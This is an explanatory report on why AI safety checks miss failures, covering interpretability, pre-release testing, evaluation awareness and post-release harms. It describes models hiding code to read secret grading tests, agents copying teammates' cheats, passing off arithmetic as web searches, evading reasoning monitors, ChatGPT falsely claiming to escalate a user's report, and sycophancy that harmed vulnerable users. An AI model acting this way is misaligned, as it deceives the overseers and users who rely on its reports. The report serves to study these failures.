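The training does not directly reward true sentences, and fluent ones are easy to believe, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

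The tools corrected Anthropic's understanding of how the models behaved, but the company still released both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### Disappointing results

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers derived a direction in the model's activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and this simple method beat the sparse autoencoders that the field had spent years on. Google DeepMind's team had already had a similar disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that the detector had not seen before. They compared sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations marks a harmful request.

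The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single feature could not fit its training examples. A detector combining about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but did noticeably worse on new ones. Retraining the sparse autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe. The team had expected features to generalise better because they were supposed to be closer to the concepts the model uses. After these results, the team stopped giving priority to research on sparse autoencoders.

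*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders with simpler techniques. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well using the wrong set of concepts.

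By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main aim. It was disappointed with progress, including its own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. It now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest method first and measures whether the method helps.

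These results cast more doubt on compiling a complete inventory of a model's concepts than on studying its internal activity at all. Linear probes also use that activity, and they work well when developers know what to look for and have examples. Sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding possibilities that nobody had thought of, so Google DeepMind keeps them for exploration.

Single neurons may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in openly available models. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but they needed no labelled examples.

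### Amodei's deadline

In 2025 Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would be highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to know so little about systems that powerful. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

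With that date approaching, Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to more immediate work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, explains that over the past year the team has shifted its focus substantially from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this research involves detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted actions, including recent cyberattacks by Claude on real systems.

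Lindsey attributes the change partly to demand. Anthropic's models have done things that the company must explain to the public, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. This makes interpretability more useful to a developer than it was in 2025. But investigating one incident is much easier than reliably detecting most faults, because the investigators already know where to look.

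### Written reasoning

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People can read it without special tools, and it is often revealing. In the 2025 tests where models resorted to blackmail, it showed that they had not done so by accident. MIRI quotes the researchers who ran the tests as saying that the models "reasoned their way" to such behaviour.

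Written reasoning was also the main evidence after agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running at the time. Outside investigators later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched their report and OpenAI's for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none.

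A chain of thought is text the model generates, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, the standard school method. Inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to do it separately.

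That mismatch is harmless, but others could mislead someone who relies on the answer. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched the steps it wrote down.

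Written reasoning can also be accurate but incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing anything about Texas. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their chain of thought.

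### Is prediction enough?

A developer might be able to control its model without understanding the model's inner workings if it could predict the model's behaviour well. Amodei points out that people understand many systems, including economies, only in general terms, yet sometimes still control them. Before releasing a model, some developers already simulate its use to forecast misbehaviour.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes how his team at the research organisation Transluce plans to train one AI system on a large and varied set of experiments on another, until it can answer questions about the second system's behaviour. An auditor might ask whether the second system has an objective that it would not disclose. The first system would provide test cases with its answer, so that people could check the answer without needing to know how either network works.

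Prediction has the advantage that a developer can check it against what happens. If a company expects its chatbot to fabricate one answer in a thousand, ordinary use will soon show whether the company is right. For faults that common, a good forecast may be more useful than a partial account of the circuits involved. Developers can also sometimes find the cause of a fault without looking inside the network. OpenAI, for example, explained why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins by examining the rewards used in training.

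The argument is weaker for rare and serious failures. A developer has few or no past cases to check a forecast against, and the model may behave well because it recognises a test. Amodei compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to find deception with asking people whether they are terrorists. Evidence from inside the model is valuable here because it depends less on that behaviour.

Even a partial explanation of a model's behavior can be useful. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, one direction in the model's internal activations was enough to expose a misleading score. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and no current method can rule out dangerous tendencies in a frontier model that its developer has not imagined.

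## Why do tests before release miss failures?

Developers judge their models mostly by trying them out, since nobody can inspect a model for every dangerous tendency. Pre-release testing is all the evaluation done before people outside the company can use a model, from automated question sets to red-teaming. It can miss a failure because the failure is too rare to turn up, nobody wrote a test for it, or the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Running more of the same tests helps mainly with rare failures, and even then less than one might expect.

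### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and its developer tests *n* conversations picked independently at random. Each goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the developer sees no failures, *p* may still be above zero. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* for which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

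(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A thousand conversations without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or about one in 333.

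*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including that failure (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095). For a 95% chance, the company would have to test about 30 million conversations.

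The public would run into the same failure every day. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion users by early November 2026. Even if only one in ten of them had a conversation on a given day, the failure would occur about 12 times that day. If a test of 1 million conversations found no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million under the rule of three, which would mean about 360 failures a day.

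The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that someone recognises each failure. A developer learns much less from ten thousand variations on one prompt than from ten thousand unrelated prompts. A new kind of failure is easy to overlook if it appears only once. When Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their automated audit would reliably detect a kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three alone would have given one in 233,000.

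A developer can improve its chances of finding a failure by testing prompts that are likely to provoke it. It can then correct its estimate of the failure rate to account for how it chose the prompts. But to choose them, it needs some idea of what provokes the failure.

### Failures that nobody thought to test

People use frontier models for almost anything, so no developer can list every use in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for frontier models, because their capabilities depend on the prompt, context, tools and surrounding software.

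A model can score well on existing tests and still have a fault they don't measure, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o's flattery. In a stranger case, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classed it as a form of reward hacking. The arithmetic might be correct, but the user would be misled about where the answer came from. A tester listing possible faults in advance would be unlikely to think of this one.

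Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before launch. This is encouraging because nobody had to anticipate the fault, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Prompts unlike real use

Testers often choose prompts because they are difficult or likely to make a model fail. One such set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on it in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at launch. Prompts like these are good for finding weaknesses, but they cannot directly show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. They can also mislead testers about whether a new model is better, since it may handle the old hard cases well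 but do worse elsewhere.

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast misbehaviour from ordinary conversations instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
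3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading procedures to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered forbidden or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and the other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished a task that was not done. GPT-5 graded the replies. The results may not hold for ChatGPT's large business customers, the coding tool Codex, software that reaches the models through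 OpenAI's programming interface, or conversations with attached files, because the sample left these out.

The researchers first checked whether deployment simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common. They could compare it with Challenging Prompts in nine categories, all of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%), little better than chance.

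Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism, where the set recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was still more accurate, with nine of ten predictions right compared with seven for Challenging Prompts, but ten cases is a small sample.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But the previous-rate baseline, a much cruder method that assumes each fault will be exactly as common in the new model as in the old one, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

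This was partly because many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of them. Developers don't know in advance which categories will change this much, but those are the ones they most need to be warned about. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

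| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misstated tool results would have clearly warned OpenAI that the problem was about to triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low. An estimate that assumed GPT-5.2's rate would have been about three times too low.

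To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the conversations matched real use exactly, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies were generated with different software from the real product, a problem they have since fixed.

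Testing is harder for agents, which are models that use tools to take a series of actions. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. Testing it on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, but recreating all of them is often impractical.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have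 the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. The agent under test might still notice differences that the judge missed.

Outside researchers cannot see a company's private conversations, but they can run a less accurate version of the method on public ones. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, so the conversations were useful even though they were old and came from much weaker models.

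Every version of the method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If the new model has new abilities, old conversations may not reveal the faults that come with them. Rates also change after launch. In a typical category, they varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings during that time.

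### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. The copy labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

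The tests included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. The copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

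These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it did so while taking the test or that it would have acted differently in real use. A model that recognises a mathematics competition, for example, has no obvious reason to change its answers.

The model's written reasoning is somewhat better evidence, because nobody had asked it about testing. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of samples from one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 26.8% from another, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about how people might oversee or grade its work appeared in 62–76% of samples from these tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The researchers used another model to judge whether such reasoning had affected GPT-5.2's decisions, and it flagged an influence more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

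Even this evidence depends on one model's reading of another's reasoning, which may be incomplete. Changing a model's awareness of being tested and observing the effect provides more convincing evidence. When Anthropic did this in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased.

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, for example if it treats the test as fiction, as Claude may have done in the blackmail scenario. A developer who knows that a model recognised a test therefore still cannot tell whether the result overstates or understates the model's safety.

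Realistic prompts reduce the problem, but developers cannot test every behaviour with them, because ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to sabotage its overseers or help design a weapon. To test such behaviour, a developer usually has to invent a situation, and a capable model may notice that it is invented.

### Cheating on the test

A model can also make a test's results unreliable through reward hacking. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that reward hacking had prevented it from reliably measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

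METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that the model completes successfully half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

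Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model on METR's usual testing setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR therefore calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
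|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding holes in the test, and produces a figure far beyond the length of any task METR set. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

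METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

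METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because the model did it openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught similar behaviour inside the company. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but developers would also hope to detect less misbehaviour after better training, so they need other evidence to tell improvement from concealment.

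### Agents that behave differently in groups

Most tests examine one model working alone, but companies now often use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution would fail it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test cases. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test, or by stopping to report the problem. It could also cheat by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

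When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated.

The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was missing. A tester could easily write such a sentence without expecting it to affect the results.

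The record had an even larger effect when it contained a successful cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. In another, a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

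Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Changing only the label on identical code made a large difference, and agents often mentioned the label in their reasoning. But agents could also see in the record a method that worked when every honest solution had failed, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the system had rejected.

The habit of cheating could carry over to a second problem. When the second problem came in the same conversation and had an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

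Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%. On a second problem no agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

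These results come mostly from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The other OpenAI models Vaid tested were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see one. Every task was a programming problem with a deliberate error. The experiments therefore cannot show how often cheating would start or spread in real teams of agents.

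They do show that a model that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat more once it joins a team, even though neither its weights nor the rule against cheating has changed. Vaid recommends that developers also test frontier models in settings where the models can see other agents' graded work.

### Lack of time

With more time, a developer could sample more conversations, build better simulations and replace tasks on which models cheat. Extra time would help less with evaluation awareness, unless the developer used it to make the tests more realistic. Competition gives companies a reason to release models sooner, but outsiders can rarely see how much testing the companies skip as a result.

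In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without publishing a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reports to the US government in 2023 and made similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google DeepMind said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, it had not published one. It also did not answer questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

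Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep such basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. But a late report is only weak evidence of rushed testing, since Google may have tested the model thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. Still, the delay prevented outsiders from checking the tests for gaps before the public started using the model.

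OpenAI's work on deployment simulation shows more directly how testing can fall behind a release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the launch. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after the public began using the model. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the real rates, so the comparison was still fair. The new forecasts scored better than the first, but they came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

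## What does public use reveal that testing missed?

Once a model is public, hundreds of millions of people use it for purposes its testers never considered, and some talk to it for months. OpenAI treats what it learns from them as part of its safety work. It has defended this practice, known as iterative deployment, at length.

### OpenAI's case for learning from release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the main argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. According to OpenAI, most expert predictions about the field have been wrong so far, which makes it very hard to plan "in a vacuum". A company finds out what actually goes wrong by releasing its systems.

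OpenAI had no pre-release test for a model that passes off arithmetic as a web search. Even deployment simulation, the company's most realistic way of forecasting misbehaviour, depends on earlier public releases, because it replays conversations that the public had with those models.

OpenAI also expects gradual release to give people, governments and institutions time to experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, adapt the economy, pass regulation, and work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. Scott Alexander, who had criticised the launch of ChatGPT, restated this part of OpenAI's case in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. On this view, technical and political problems are both easier to prepare for when change is gradual and there are concrete AI systems to think about.

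The last claim is that lessons carry over to the next system. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, which is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before, a developer can correct mistakes while they are small and faces fewer situations where it has "one shot to get it right". OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

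That last claim depends on how closely later models resemble earlier ones. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and in 2025 that it might limit some systems to trusted users. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, thought the 2025 text still favoured release too strongly, according to Fortune (2025).

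### From a failure to a better test

Public use makes the next model safer only if the developer collects logs and reports, diagnoses faults, fixes them, writes tests for them, and runs those tests before the next release. A fault can slip through at any of these steps.

At release, the developer needs a record of exactly what it changed, or it will struggle to trace a new fault to its cause. Keeping this record is difficult because a single update to ChatGPT may combine many small changes that different people tested separately.

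The developer then needs to see how people use the model, but some conversations are off limits. In their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and left out ChatGPT's temporary chats. Somebody also has to search the remaining conversations for the right kinds of harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

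Users' complaints can also fail to reach the developer. In May 2025 ChatGPT spent weeks persuading Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the logs contained strong evidence of a problem.

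To diagnose a fault, the developer needs earlier versions of the model for comparison, along with the data and rewards used in training. Several changes may have caused the fault together, in which case examining each one alone will not reveal the cause. To fix the fault, the developer needs evidence that the repair works and has to accept any resulting loss of usefulness or popularity.

A new test needs examples of the fault and agreement on what a good answer is, though that agreement is often incomplete. Clinicians who graded answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Finally, a bad result must be able to stop a launch. Before May 2025, OpenAI mostly used its tests for fabrication and deception to track progress.

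### The flattering update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through this whole process in public. OpenAI published two accounts, and *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second account, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases.

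Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users receive a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day when they had it.

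OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without live users, gave reassuring results on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had already published guidelines that its models should avoid it, and its researchers were working on related problems. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy by name. On either account, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from users than to its testers'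 unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and users soon shared examples, including a chatbot reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI finished restoring an older version about four days later.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and this version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The public outcry led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery, but hundreds of millions of people still had a milder form of it.

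After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early-access phase for people willing to give direct feedback. These are sensible changes, of the kind iterative deployment is supposed to produce. But OpenAI hardly needed the public to discover sycophancy, because a competitor had been able to test for it for about three years and OpenAI's own staff had sensed it before launch.

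### Why approval pointed the wrong way

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when they read it, but not whether the answer was true or whether the user regretted following it a month later. People who describe a business plan often enjoy hearing that it is brilliant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can include exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers without improving the answers.

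OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up ratings in training, then judged the A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Flattery can improve all of these measures, so the candidate that scored best was likely to be one of the more flattering ones. The tests looked like independent evidence that the training had worked, but they partly measured what the training had rewarded. Rewarding thumbs-up would have done less damage if OpenAI had also checked the model in a way that flattery could not influence.

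A bigger trial would not have solved this, because adding users makes an average more precise but does not remove a bias that most of them share. It helped that, after release, users could read one another's conversations and complain in words. The vocal critics were right to disagree with the trial's average rating.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to find tiresome, but it may not help when a user grows attached to the chatbot and remains very satisfied with it.

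### Distress in long conversations

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine gave an early sign that long conversations bring out behaviour that short ones do not. In extended conversations, its new chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, made threatening comments and told a columnist for The New York Times that it loved him. The behaviour became widely known because it was bizarre and a journalist had encountered it.

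Much of what went wrong in 2025 could be mistaken for good service, because ChatGPT told people that it understood them and that their ideas were brilliant. It encouraged an accountant in New York to believe that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

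Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The company denies responsibility for his death. According to PolitiFact, it argues that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use.

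Such cases cannot establish how often ChatGPT causes a crisis rather than merely being in use during one, but they do show how slowly this kind of evidence emerges. Seven more parties sued in November 2025, and by February 2026 a court had combined several cases into one proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In March 2025 Altman and other executives got a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. That month OpenAI published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), based on research with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is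 a correlation, and people who were already lonely may have used it more.

The safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a fuller text of the Times investigation, reports that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence as early as 2020, when an app called Replika used the company's technology to offer artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Public use had already revealed the risk five years earlier, so the difficulty was in acting on it.

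A test that grades one answer at a time could hardly have found the problem. A warm reply that invites an upset person to keep talking is usually good, but it may be bad in the fourth hour of a conversation with someone who has stopped seeing their friends. Deployment simulation also stops after one new reply, so it cannot show how the user and the model would influence each other over the following weeks. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns in preliminary experiments, but their graders looked for faults in a single reply.

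### How many people are affected

OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column of the table applies them to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
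|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

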